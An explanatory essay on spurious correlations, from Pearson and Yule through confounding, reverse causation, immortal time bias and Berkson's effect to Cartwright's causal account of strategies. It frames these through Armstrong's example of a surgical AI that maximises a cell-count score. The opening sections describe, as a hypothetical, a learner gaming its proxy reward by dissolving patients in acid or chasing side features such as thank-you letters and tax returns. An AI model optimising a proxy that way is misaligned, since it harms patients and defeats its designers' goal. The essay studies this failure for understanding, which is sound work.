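# Spurious correlations between a good outcome and its side features, and why they mislead a reward-maximising learner

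## What is a side feature, and when is its correlation with a good outcome spurious?

A spurious correlation is a real statistical association between two things that does not show what changing one of them would do to the other. Statisticians have worried about such correlations since the 1890s. They are a particular problem for a machine that learns from records of success, because other things usually accompany a good outcome. Patients who recover from an operation also go home, return to work and write letters to the hospital, and a learner that has only the records may try to get more letters rather than more recoveries.

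The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example of this from cancer surgery in *If I were a well-intentioned AI* (2020), a series of posts in which he plays the part of an AI that means well but knows little. The AI's designers want it to cure cancer. They have shown it surgeons cutting out growths, and have scored each operation by roughly how many cancerous cells remained in the patient, with fewer being better. The AI must now choose between three options itself. It can cut with a scalpel, as the surgeons did, use a laser, which removes the growth much more effectively, or dissolve the patient in acid, which gets rid of the cancer cells more effectively still.

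The *goal* is what the designers want to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this example, the goal is for the patient to be rid of the cancer and go on living. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as the count of remaining cells. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the learner to maximise. It is usually a proxy, and here it is the score, which rises as the cell count falls. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of cases from which the learner's data came, which for this AI means operations by human surgeons with scalpels.

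Laser and acid both lie outside that distribution, so the AI cannot tell from novelty alone which of them to avoid. Banning everything new would exclude both, and would limit the AI to surgery about as good as the best it had copied.

Often, developers have nothing as easy to count as cells. They then ask people which of two outcomes they prefer, train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Armstrong's AI does not have a reward model, but the example could easily include one. Doctors would read pairs of patient files and pick the operation that went better, and the model would learn to predict their choices from whatever the files contain.

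### Six things that go with a high score

To tell the laser from the acid, the AI could check follow-up data for what tends to accompany a high score. Armstrong lists six plausible features, which he imagined rather than measured: surviving the operation, surviving for some years after it, complaining about pain, paying more taxes, being more prone to dementia, and thanking the surgeon. People want the first two. Thanks and taxes are incidental (patients who live longer pay more tax). Nobody wants pain or dementia. Dementia comes with longer life, and Armstrong expects successful patients to complain about pain because the others, having heard that the operation failed, have worse things to complain about. That last guess is debatable, since failed operations hurt too, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

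A *side feature* is a measurable property that accompanies the outcome but that the designers did not intend to reward. Thanks, taxes, dementia and complaints are side features. Survival is not, because it is part of the goal. The score omits survival, which is why acid scores so well.

The AI cannot learn this sorting from its data, because all six columns in the table of past operations go up when the score goes up. *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (Armstrong, 2020) gives a simpler example of the same problem. An AI has learned to go through a maze to a red door, which was the only red object there, and the episode ended when it arrived. It is then put in a maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. Its training fits a reward for reaching red doors, for reaching doors or for reaching red objects. It also fits a reward for every turn spent standing next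 to one of these, though Armstrong thinks this is less likely. His AI would visit both the door and the window, in an order that depends on the layout and on how probable each reward seems, and it would accept some loss for the chance to ask. Redness and doors always went together in training, so the old episodes cannot show which of them mattered.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use "correlation" for any observed relationship, linear or not, in which a change in one variable tends to coincide with a change in another. They also give a popular test for causation, under which a correlation is causal if intervening on one variable (changing its value) also changes the other.

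In symbols, let G be the goal and S a side feature, each either present (1) or absent (0). The two are associated when observing S changes the probability of G:

P(G = 1 | S = 1) ≠ P(G = 1 | S = 0)

An *intervention* sets S from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it, and the notation for this is do(S = s). The effect of the intervention is a different quantity:

P(G = 1 | do(S = 1)) − P(G = 1 | do(S = 0))

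The correlation is spurious when the association is real but does not show what this second quantity is. In the simplest case, the second quantity is zero.

Suppose that surgeons operate on 100 patients and cure 50. Of the cured patients, 40 say thank you, and of the others, 10 do. The cure rate is therefore 80% among patients who gave thanks and 20% among those who did not, and this gap of 60 percentage points is not due to chance. If the hospital then makes every patient sign a thank-you card, all 100 give thanks, but the surgeons have still cured 50. Even if giving thanks raised a patient's chance of being cured by two points, the other 58 points of the gap would still be misleading.

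The word "spurious" is a little misleading, because the correlation is real and only its causal interpretation, that thanks cure people, is false. Bell and Wang's example is the moon, whose phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the brightness, so the correlation between them is spurious, yet a model that predicted the tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

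### How the word got this meaning

The causal definition took decades to arrive. The International Encyclopedia of Statistical Science, in its entry *Spurious Correlation*, traces the term back at least to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1897, and Pearson's first case concerned arithmetic. Take three quantities that vary independently, and divide the first and the second by the third. The two ratios will correlate, because whenever the common divisor happens to be large both ratios come out small. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the size of the effect. Write v for a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. For small variations the correlation between the ratios is approximately

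ρ = v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

which comes to 0.5 when all three quantities vary equally. Someone could measure three bones from the human skeleton, group the measurements in threes entirely at random, and still find the correlation.

Pearson also used "spurious" for correlations that come from mixing groups. When an investigator pools several unlike groups, a correlation can appear that exists in none of them, and a lecture slide called *Pearson's Shock* quotes him as saying that it "may properly be called spurious". This is closer to modern usage. Suppose one of two hospitals has younger patients, who are cured more often, and friendlier staff, who are thanked more often. Thanks and cures might be uncorrelated within each hospital but would still be correlated in the pooled records. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits the two men with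 the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since.

*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) compares the death rate with the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation was 0.9512. If the 46 yearly pairs had been independent draws from an uncorrelated population, the standard error would have been 1/√46, or about 0.147, and the observed correlation would have been more than six standard errors from zero. Yule put the odds against such a result at many millions to one. He imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science, but he rejected that explanation. He thought the correlation was a fluke and the ordinary standard-error formula was badly wrong.

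His explanation was that successive years are not independent draws. To show the effect, he took two sine waves a quarter of a period apart, whose correlation over a full cycle is exactly zero. Within a short window, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 if the lines slope the same way and close to −1 if they slope opposite ways. Each happens half the time. Lengthening the window pulls the possible values towards zero, but the values furthest from zero remain the most common. Because successive years are not independent, forty-six years of steady decline provide closer to one observation's worth of evidence than forty-six.

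The correlation between church weddings and mortality was spurious in the modern sense if, as Yule's enthusiast argued, the two had a common cause. Yule thought there was no lasting association to explain. To tell these cases apart, we need to distinguish the correlation in a sample from the correlation in the population, as Johansen (2007) proposes in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*. Johansen too, however, uses "spurious" and "nonsense" as names for one concept.

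Statisticians already had a check for suspicious correlations when the economist Herbert Simon wrote about them in 1954. They held a third variable fixed and saw whether the correlation disappeared. When the relations among X, Y and a third variable Z are linear, the correlation between X and Y disappears if it equals the product of their correlations with Z. Simon argued that this check needs a precise account of the causal order among the variables, because the equality holds whether Z causes both X and Y, or X causes Z and Z causes Y. Surgery that lengthens life by removing cancer cells is an example of the second case. Surgery no longer correlates with survival when the number of cells is held fixed, even though its benefit is not spurious.

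The encyclopedia's modern definition of a spurious correlation still requires a third variable, which the model omits and to which both correlated things are related. Its example comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who had a fictitious friend use invented data to test whether storks bring babies. This definition is too narrow for the surgery example, because the cure itself produces the thank-you cards without a third variable. The intervention test covers both cases.

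### Chance, and looser uses of the word

A chance correlation in a small sample is a different problem, though many writers also call it spurious. If two of four patients recover, both may happen to have worn red socks. When cases are independent and there is no true correlation, the standard error is 1/√n, which is a third for nine patients and a hundredth for ten thousand, so the correlation with socks soon disappears. The correlation between recovery and thanks remains, and more data of the same kind only measures it more precisely. A learner with a billion records has largely solved the problem of chance correlations, unless it has also searched through billions of features, but has made no progress on spurious ones. People find chance patterns hard to dismiss. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites work in which even people with statistical training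 read causal relations into randomly generated data.

Sources define "spurious correlation" differently. The course slides *Association Not Causation* reserve the term for correlations found by data dredging, which means trying many comparisons and keeping the striking ones, and list confounding and reverse causation separately. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, uses the term for both coincidence and confounding, as do Bell and Wang. It is better to exclude coincidence from the term, because coincidence and confounding have different remedies.

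In machine learning, the meaning of "spurious" has moved further from its original one. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a human would not have used it, or it was socially harmful. These criteria don't always match the causal definition. For example, the link between tides and moonlight is spurious in the causal sense but still holds on new data.

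"Confounder" is also used inconsistently. In causal research, it means a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that most machine-learning research uses it in another sense, and recommends "shortcut" for those cases.

### Acid and tax returns

Armstrong's example invites two mistakes, which are easy to run together because both end in absurd medicine.

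A learner that maximises only the score ends up using acid. The link between score and goal is not spurious here, because surgery cures people by removing cancer cells, and a surgeon who leaves fewer of them behind has usually done more good. But that link held among ordinary operations, and using acid is nothing like an ordinary operation. Armstrong classes the case as *extremal Goodhart*, a branch of Goodhart's law (the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises for it). At extreme values of the proxy, conditions may be very different from those in which the correlation arose.

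The other mistake is to pursue the correlates. Armstrong describes an AI that sensibly chooses the laser, but also prompts its patients to thank it and fill out their tax returns, causes them some excessive pain, and avoids reducing their risk of dementia. It does these extra things because a safeguard he proposes makes it preserve the usual accompaniments of successful surgery. None of them treats the cancer, however much the AI does them. When a proxy correlates with a goal without causing it, so that raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged, the failure is called *causal Goodhart*.

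We can tell the mistakes apart by the effect of a small step, since leaving slightly fewer cancer cells helps the patient, whereas filing slightly more tax does not. Moderation therefore protects against the use of acid but not against the pursuit of tax returns. Follow-up data also catches only the first mistake. It would reveal the use of acid at once, because the patients would be dead, with no thanks or tax payments recorded. It would not reveal an AI that pursues signatures and tax forms, because every column would look the way it does after a good operation.

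A learner whose reward is the cell count alone gains nothing from tax returns. It would gain something if its reward also increased with them, and a reward model could easily learn to reward them. If the files that doctors preferred tended to contain thank-you letters and long tax records, both features would help the model predict the doctors' verdicts.

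## How do incidental features come to correlate with a good outcome?

In Armstrong's surgery example, thanks, taxes, dementia and complaints all correlate with a high score, but for different reasons. The statistician Barrowman (2014) gives four reasons in *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion* why two things may correlate even though the first does not cause the second: chance, a common cause, the way investigators select their subjects, and the second causing the first. More data removes only chance. The surgery example also adds a variant, because a successful operation gives people more time for anything to happen to them.

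In the diagrams below, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first causes the second.

### Common causes

A patient in good health before the operation is more likely to survive it. The same patient is more likely to have a job, and therefore to pay tax.

tax paid ← health before the operation → survival

Suppose a hospital operates on 100 fit patients and 100 frail ones. Of the fit patients, 80% survive and 80% pay a lot of tax. Of the frail patients, 40% survive and 20% pay a lot of tax. Within each group, high taxpayers survive as often as everyone else. But in the pooled records, the 100 high taxpayers are 80 fit patients and 20 frail ones, of whom 64 + 8 = 72 survive. The other 100 patients are 20 fit and 80 frail, of whom 16 + 32 = 48 survive.

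There is a simple formula for this. Let p be the share of fit patients, and let Δs and Δg be the differences between fit and frail patients in the probability of the side feature S and of the goal G. If S and G are independent within each group, their covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) is

Cov(S, G) = p(1 − p) × Δs × Δg

which here is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06. It is zero only if all the patients are alike in health, or if health makes no difference to one of the two. Health affects a great many things, so a great many features will correlate with survival in this way.

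Barrowman cites a 1999 study that found that children who slept with a night light before the age of two were more likely to be short-sighted. Other researchers then showed that short-sighted parents were more likely to leave a light on. The parents may have been the common cause, since they choose the lighting and also pass on their genes.

A common cause can make even a harmful thing correlate with a good outcome. Barrowman imagines an investment strategy that is popular among wealthy people but loses money on average. Its users are still richer than other people, although they would have been richer without it.

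Medical records contain real examples of such correlations. In the 1990s, a Pittsburgh research project tried to work out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. As part of it, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of using what doctors knew when a patient arrived to predict whether the patient would die. Of the 14,199 adults in their data, from 78 American hospitals, about 11% died. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a newer type of model on the same patients. This model adds up a separate risk score for each variable, so readers can see what it has learned about each one.

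One of the variables was blood urea nitrogen, a blood test whose result goes up with kidney damage and some other conditions. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no measurement. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy:

no blood test ← patient looks healthy → survival

Cooper and colleagues explain that the database used the same code for normal and missing values. Some of these patients may therefore have had the test and got a normal result, and in either case skipping the test did not protect anyone.

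### The asthma rule

The best-known finding from the pneumonia project is about asthma. According to Caruana and colleagues, a program that learned if-then rules concluded that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average.

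asthma → intensive care → survival

Intensive care is an intermediate step between asthma and survival, not a confounder, which would have to cause both. So the correlation was in one sense causal, since hospitals at the time gave patients better care because they had asthma. The correlation is misleading for anyone deciding whom to send home, because a patient at home doesn't get that care.

In the same records, asthma is a confounder if we ask about the effect of intensive care instead. It makes both intensive care and death more likely, so a simple comparison of intensive-care patients with the others would make intensive care look less useful than it is. Barrowman describes the same problem with drugs, called *confounding by indication*. If doctors give a new drug to their sickest patients, those patients may do worse than the rest even though the drug helps.

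The intensive-care explanation is hard to check, because Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how many of them died. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule learner run on these records but does not report the asthma rule, and neither do Cooper and colleagues. The pattern itself seems solid, because both an older statistical model and the newer one also gave asthmatic patients a lower risk. The newer model did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients were also treated earlier and more aggressively. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. That would be a second reason for their better survival, and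 nobody has published figures that would separate it from the effect of intensive care.

### When success produces the feature

Gratitude is a simpler case, in which the outcome comes first and the feature follows:

cure → thanks

Statisticians call it *reverse causation* when someone mistakes the effect for the cause. Barrowman's example is the claim that an active life protects the minds of older people. Some evidence suggests instead that people whose minds still work well find it easier to stay active.

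With thank-you letters nobody would make this mistake, because the letter arrives after the operation. But a learner may have only a table with one row per patient and no dates. We can write the joint probability of a cure and thanks in two ways:

P(G, S) = P(G) × P(S | G) = P(S) × P(G | S)

The first form fits a world where cures lead to thanks, and the second fits one where thanks lead to cures. Both give the same numbers for every cell of the table, so the learner cannot tell which world it is in, however many such rows it has.

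*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey that asked American adults how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and how they rated their health care overall. The study followed 36,428 of them for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. After adjustment for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). If patients were satisfied simply because their treatment had worked, we might expect the most satisfied to have a lower risk.

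These people answered the questions before the deaths occurred, so survival cannot have produced the satisfaction. Their state of health at the time could have affected both. The obvious objection is that very ill people rely more on their doctors, feel more grateful to them, and are also more likely to die:

satisfaction ← severity of illness → death

To test this objection, Fenton and colleagues repeated the analysis without the patients who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases. If severity explained the link, it should have weakened. Instead, the extra risk rose to 44%, with an interval from 10% to 88%. This interval overlaps the original one so much that the increase means little, but the link certainly did not disappear. The more satisfied patients also reported better physical and mental health, which we would not expect if severity explained the link.

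Critics remained unconvinced that the study had adjusted enough for illness, so several of the same researchers tried again with more people. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, used 92,952 respondents, of whom 907 died within the two years of the survey. What they found depended on what they held fixed:

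| What the comparison holds fixed | Deaths among the most satisfied quarter |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1%, against 0.9% in the other three quarters |
| Age, sex, income, education and similar | Odds 0.91 times those of the least satisfied quarter (0.73 to 1.14) |
| The above, plus health status | Odds 1.57 times (1.25 to 1.98) |
| The above, plus smoking, chronic diseases and use of care | Odds 1.59 times (1.26 to 2.02) |

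Age probably explains much of the result in the first row, since the most satisfied patients were about four years older than the others. The second row shows no clear link. The third row may differ from the second because good health makes people more satisfied with their doctors. Healthy people would then be both more satisfied and less likely to die, which would hide a link between satisfaction and higher mortality among equally healthy people.

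Fenton and colleagues suggest that higher satisfaction is associated with death because some doctors please their patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and sometimes do harm. A doctor's readiness to agree would then be a common cause of both. In their data, the most satisfied patients had 9% higher spending on prescription drugs and 12% higher odds of a hospital admission in the following year. This fits the suggestion but does not show that the extra care killed anyone. Jerant and colleagues found the link only in women, and it is hard to see why unnecessary treatment would harm only women. Further adjustment for illness did not weaken the link, which makes the severity objection less convincing, but dismissing that objection altogether would require better measures of illness than a survey provides.

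### More years in which to accumulate things

Taxes and dementia go with successful surgery for a duller reason. Suppose that patients live for ten years after a successful operation and for two years after a failed one. Everyone pays 5,000 a year in tax, and everyone who does not yet have dementia has a 2% chance of developing it each year. Over the rest of their lives, the patients pay

- after success: 10 × 5,000 = 50,000
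- after failure: 2 × 5,000 = 10,000

To find the lifetime risk of dementia, we take the chance of escaping it every year and subtract that from one:

- after success: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%
- after failure: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

In any given year, the two kinds of patient are identical. They pay the same tax and run the same risk, and the totals differ only because one group has more years:

successful operation → more years of life → more tax and more dementia

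This is a version of reverse causation, since the outcome again produces the feature, but here dividing by time removes the correlation. Tax per year of life is 5,000 in both groups. For dementia, we divide by the years people live before developing it, because nobody can develop it twice. A hundred successful patients have 18.3 cases over about 915 such years, and a hundred failed patients have 3.96 cases over 198 such years, so the rate is 2% a year in both groups.

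The totals are accurate. A patient who survives is more likely to get dementia, and a tax office could rightly use the 50,000 to forecast its income. The error is to conclude that good surgery itself damages patients' brains.

Time can also mislead when people must live for a while before they can acquire the feature. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 actors will die at 40 and half at 80, whatever honours they receive. When the 500 survivors reach 50, a jury picks 100 of them at random and gives them a prize. All the winners live to 80. The other 900 actors die at about 58 on average, because they include the 500 who died at 40. The prize therefore seems to add about 22 years to an actor's life, although it has no effect on lifespan.

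Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*. The winners were "immortal" until they were 50 in that anyone who died earlier could not have won. A fair comparison measures survival from age 50 and compares the 100 winners with the 400 other actors who were still alive at that age. All 500 then live another 30 years.

*Survival in Academy Award-Winning Actors and Actresses* (Redelmeier and Singh, 2001) reported that Oscar winners lived almost four years longer than less successful performers. People found this easy to believe because there is independent evidence that high status is good for health. But *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?* (Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley, 2006) objected that the analysis had credited winners with the years they lived before winning. Counting those years properly reduced the advantage to about one year, which was no longer statistically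 significant. Winning an Oscar may still help actors live slightly longer, but most of the original gap arose because they have to live long enough to win one.

A hospital could easily make the same mistake. It might find that patients who had attended five annual check-ups lived longer than patients who had attended one, but this would be mainly because patients have to live long enough to attend five.

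Immortal time does not bias a comparison when all the groups have the same amount of it. Fenton and colleagues counted survival from the start of the survey year, but patients answered the satisfaction questions halfway through, so everyone in the study, satisfied or not, had to survive those first months. Immortal time therefore cannot explain the difference in survival between satisfied and dissatisfied patients.

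### What gets into the records

The dead cannot complain. Patients whose operation failed can, but Armstrong expects them to talk about the failure rather than the pain. A complaint about pain therefore depends on two things:

pain → complaint about pain ← patient is alive and has nothing worse to complain about

Suppose that 100 operations succeed and 100 fail, and that 60% of patients in each group are in pain. After the successful operations, all 60 patients in pain say so. After the failed ones, 30 patients die before anyone asks them. Of the other 70, 42 are in pain, but half of those complain about the bad news instead, which leaves 21 complaints about pain. Complaints about pain therefore correlate with success in the hospital's records, by 60 to 21, even though pain was equally common in both groups.

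Edmondson (1996) came across something like this in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, and found that they had higher rates of detected errors. Her explanation was that nurses in those teams were less afraid to report a mistake:

error made → error on record ← staff willing to report it

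A correlation across only eight units could easily be a fluke. But an observer who did not know the error rates also found that staff in some units talked about mistakes much more openly than in others, which gives her explanation some further support. If she was right, a hospital that judged its teams by reported errors would have ranked them roughly backwards.

In both cases, the records contain the right people but miss some of what happened to them. Records can also leave people out, which can create a correlation between two unrelated things. Suppose that 400 patients have an operation, half are cured, and half are wealthy, with 100 patients in each of the four combinations, so wealth makes no difference to the chance of a cure. The hospital keeps in touch with every cured patient, because it is proud of them, and with every wealthy patient, because they pay for private check-ups. It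 loses touch with the 100 patients who are neither cured nor wealthy.

cure → patient stays in the records ← wealth

In the records, half of the 200 wealthy patients are cured. All 100 poorer patients are cured, because only a cure could have kept them in the records. A learner given these records would learn to treat wealth as bad for cancer patients.

This is *Berkson's effect*, after the medical statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in *Limitations of the Application of Fourfold Table Analysis to Hospital Data* (1946). He was worried about studies that looked for links between diseases by counting hospital patients. If either of two diseases can bring a person into hospital, they may be associated among the patients even if they are independent in the population. The association comes from selecting on a *common effect* of the two diseases, whereas confounding comes from a common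 cause. Barrowman notes that people may find the common effect harder to understand.

The size and direction of the effect depend on how the two reasons for selection combine. Let s₁₁ be the chance that a person with both properties enters the records, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the chances for people with only one of them, and s₀₀ the chance for people with neither. If the properties are independent in the population, their odds ratio in the records (where 1 means no association) is

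(s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

Barrowman gives the example of research on breast implants and connective tissue disease. He suggests that women with implants, and also women with the disease, may have been more willing to take part in some of the studies, which would then have contained too many women with both. Suppose that 10% of women with neither agree to take part, and 20% of women with just one of the two. If 40% of women with both agree, the odds ratio is (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1, and the selection has created no association. If 30% agree, it is 0.75, and implants seem to protect against the disease. If 80% agree, it is 2, and implants seem to cause it. Greater willingness in both groups therefore creates a false alarm only if women with both are even more willing than the two separate effects, multiplied together, would predict.

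Selection may also have contributed to the asthma rule. All 14,199 people in the pneumonia data were hospital patients, and Ambrosino and colleagues warned that a model trained on them had really learned to predict who would die in hospital. To use it for deciding who could stay at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma is a good reason to doubt the assumption. It is also a reason for admission, as is severe pneumonia:

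asthma → admission to hospital ← severe pneumonia

If doctors admitted asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia but sent home other people whose pneumonia was just as mild, the asthmatic patients in hospital would have had milder pneumonia on average than the other patients there. A smaller share of them would have died even without intensive care. The published accounts do not give the severity figures needed to check this.

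The pneumonia records also covered only the hospital stay. Cooper and colleagues counted a patient as alive if the hospital had discharged or transferred them, so someone who went home on day three and died on day five counted as a survivor. Anything that led doctors to discharge patients early would have correlated with survival in these data, whether or not it was good for them.

A statistician can produce a selection effect without losing a single patient, by holding the wrong variable fixed. To hold health status fixed is to compare only people who report the same health, and this works in much the same way as admitting only those people to the study. Suppose that cheerful people give higher marks both to their doctors and to their own health:

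cheerfulness → self-rated health ← actual health

Among people who rate their health the same, the cheerful ones will then be sicker than the gloomy ones and also more satisfied with their doctors. This would produce the pattern Jerant and colleagues found, in which satisfaction had no clear link to death until they adjusted for health. Their last comparison is evidence against this explanation. It included chronic diseases, prescriptions and hospital visits, which should have picked up some of the hidden illness, yet the link did not weaken. But the disease count covered only eight conditions, so it could have missed much of that illness.

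### Why cured patients pay more tax

Real features rarely have just one of these origins. Suppose that a hospital obtains tax records for its former cancer patients and finds the following averages:

| | Successful operation | Failed operation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per year before the operation | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Tax per year after the operation | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Years lived after the operation | 10 | 2 |
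| Total tax after the operation | 70,000 | 10,000 |

The gap in total tax is 60,000. Part of it comes from a common cause, because the successful patients already paid 1,000 a year more before their operations. Perhaps people with higher incomes see a doctor sooner, when the cancer is easier to remove. Another part comes from reverse causation, because people went back to work and earned more after a successful operation, which added a further 1,000 a year. The successful patients also paid tax for eight more years.

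It would be convenient to say how much of the 60,000 belongs to each, but there is no single right answer. If the successful patients had paid only 5,000 a year, their eight extra years would still have produced 40,000. If they had lived for only two years, their extra 2,000 a year would have produced 4,000. That leaves 16,000, which comes from paying the higher amount during the extra years:

60,000 = (8 × 5,000) + (2 × 2,000) + (8 × 2,000)

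The last term exists only because the successful patients both lived longer and paid more each year. An analyst can assign it to the extra years, to the higher payments, or partly to each, and these choices are equally consistent with the arithmetic.

Selection may also have changed the gap. Suppose the hospital can find tax records only for people who filed at least one return after the operation, and that for every failed patient in the table, another died within weeks and never filed. If those missing patients paid nothing, the average for all failed operations is 5,000 rather than 10,000, and the true gap is 65,000. Leaving them out made the correlation look weaker than it was. The correlation would have looked stronger than it was if the hospital had instead lost track of successful patients who moved abroad and stopped paying tax.

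The hospital can correct for some of this. It can compare tax per year instead of total tax, which removes the effect of the extra years, and it can subtract what each patient paid before the operation, which removes at least the income difference that already existed. But the hospital cannot tell from the tax records how many patients are missing from them. For that, it would need the list of everyone it operated on.

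## Why can a feature predict success and still be useless to act on?

In the 1970s, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright received a letter from TIAA-CREF, a company that sells insurance to college teachers. The company admitted that buying its life insurance would not make her live longer, but pointed out that its policyholders live longer, on average, than the customers of ordinary insurers. Cartwright (1979) built an argument about causation on this letter in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*.

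Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, later explained that professors tend to have good health and healthy habits, which is why they live longer and why the company can insure them cheaply. The correlation is therefore useful to the insurer, which only needs to predict when its customers will die, but not to a customer who wants to live longer.

### Receiving a warm letter and writing one

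We can put numbers on the difference. Let G measure how well an operation went, on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance is 1, and let S measure the warmth of the patient's thank-you letter. Suppose that both follow bell curves, and that

S = G + noise

where the noise also has mean 0 and variance 1 and has nothing to do with G. It stands for the patient's temperament, since some people write warmly about everything. The variance of S is then 1 + 1 = 2, its covariance with G is 1, and the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

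Suppose a letter arrives with a warmth of 2. Results and temperament contribute equally to the variation in letters, so the best guess gives each of them half the credit:

E[G | S = 2] = (covariance ÷ variance of S) × 2 = ½ × 2 = 1

This is good news about the patient. The chance that the operation went better than average is now about 92%, up from 50% before the letter arrived.

Now suppose that the hospital writes the letter itself, makes it just as warm, and has the patient sign it. The equation for S no longer applies, because the hospital has replaced it with S = 2. Nothing has happened to G, so

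E[G | do(S = 2)] = 0

A warmer letter would not help. If the hospital wrote one with a warmth of 10, someone who took it for a real letter would predict a G of 5, but the true average G would still be 0.

The same thing happens when S and G share a common cause. Let H be the patient's health before the operation, let S now be the tax they pay, and suppose that G = H + noise and S = H + noise, where H and the two independent noise terms each have variance 1. The correlation between S and G falls to 0.5. Half of the variation in S comes from H, so when we observe S = 2, we expect H to be 1 and therefore G to be 1. Raising H by 1 would raise both G and S by 1, but making the patient pay more tax would change neither H nor G.

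Finally, imagine a world in which warm letters heal people. Let S have variance 2, from causes other than G, and let G = S/2 + noise, with noise variance ½. Then G has variance 2/4 + ½ = 1, and its covariance with S is ½ × 2 = 1. These figures are the same as in the world where good results produce warm letters, but here writing a warm letter improves the outcome.

| How the world works | Expected G after observing S = 2 | Expected G after setting S = 2 |
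|---|---|---|
| G causes S | 1 | 0 |
| H causes both | 1 | 0 |
| S causes G | 1 | 1 |

A learner that chooses S needs the right-hand column, which it cannot work out from the records alone. It could ignore that column if it only had to predict G.

### Why strategies need causal laws

Cartwright reached a similar conclusion without bell curves. She started from the claim that whether a strategy works is an objective fact. In her example, the French found during a canal project that spraying oil on swamps helped to stop malaria, while burying contaminated blankets was useless. This was true regardless of what they believed about malaria or how much they wanted to be rid of it. She then asked what makes one strategy effective and another not.

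Bertrand Russell argued that science contains only *laws of association*, which describe how often things occur together. If he was right, those laws must also account for the difference between good and bad strategies. Decision theorists commonly took this view, counting a strategy S as effective for a goal G whenever P(G | S) > P(G). By that standard, buying the insurance is an effective way to live longer.

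Cartwright's repair was to compare people who are alike in everything else that causes the goal. Let K₁, K₂ and so on be the possible combinations of those other causes. Then S is an effective strategy for G if

Σ P(G | S, Kⱼ) × P(Kⱼ) > Σ P(G | Kⱼ) × P(Kⱼ)

The formula weights each group by its share of everyone in the situation, rather than by its share of the people who have S.

Suppose that half of a population is healthy, and that 60% of healthy people and 30% of the others reach the age of 85, whether or not they are insured. If 80% of policyholders are healthy but only 20% of other people are, then 54% of policyholders reach 85, compared with 36% of everyone else. Cartwright's formula weights the rates for healthy and other people by their shares of the whole population. This gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45% with or without the policy, so the policy has no effect on the chance of reaching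 85.

The same adjustment can reveal a cause that isn't visible in the raw figures. In another of her examples, smoking causes heart disease but smokers happen to exercise more. Suppose that among people who exercise, 10% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get heart disease, and that among people who don't, 40% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers do. Smokers have the higher rate in both groups. But if 90% of smokers exercise and only 10% of non-smokers do, the overall rates are 13% for smokers and 27.5% for non-smokers. Someone who acted on the overall rates would take up smoking to prevent heart disease, and would raise their risk of it.

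The formula works only if K contains the right factors, and choosing them requires knowledge of causal laws. Leaving out exercise makes smoking look healthy. Including an irrelevant factor can be just as bad, because grouping people by it can also reverse a correlation. Cartwright illustrates this with a real dispute about the graduate school at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men. When statisticians looked at each department separately, the difference mostly disappeared, because women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected the most people. Many people accepted this as a defence. Nobody would have accepted it if grouping applicants by roller-skating ability had made the difference disappear. We treat the two groupings differently because we already know that applying to a popular department causes rejection and that skating does not.

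The example is less tidy than Cartwright makes it, because her own rule forbids holding fixed anything on the causal path from S to G, and an applicant's sex may well influence which department she applies to. The department should then be held fixed if the question is about admissions committees, but not if it is about everything that keeps women out. The choice of K therefore depends even more on causal knowledge.

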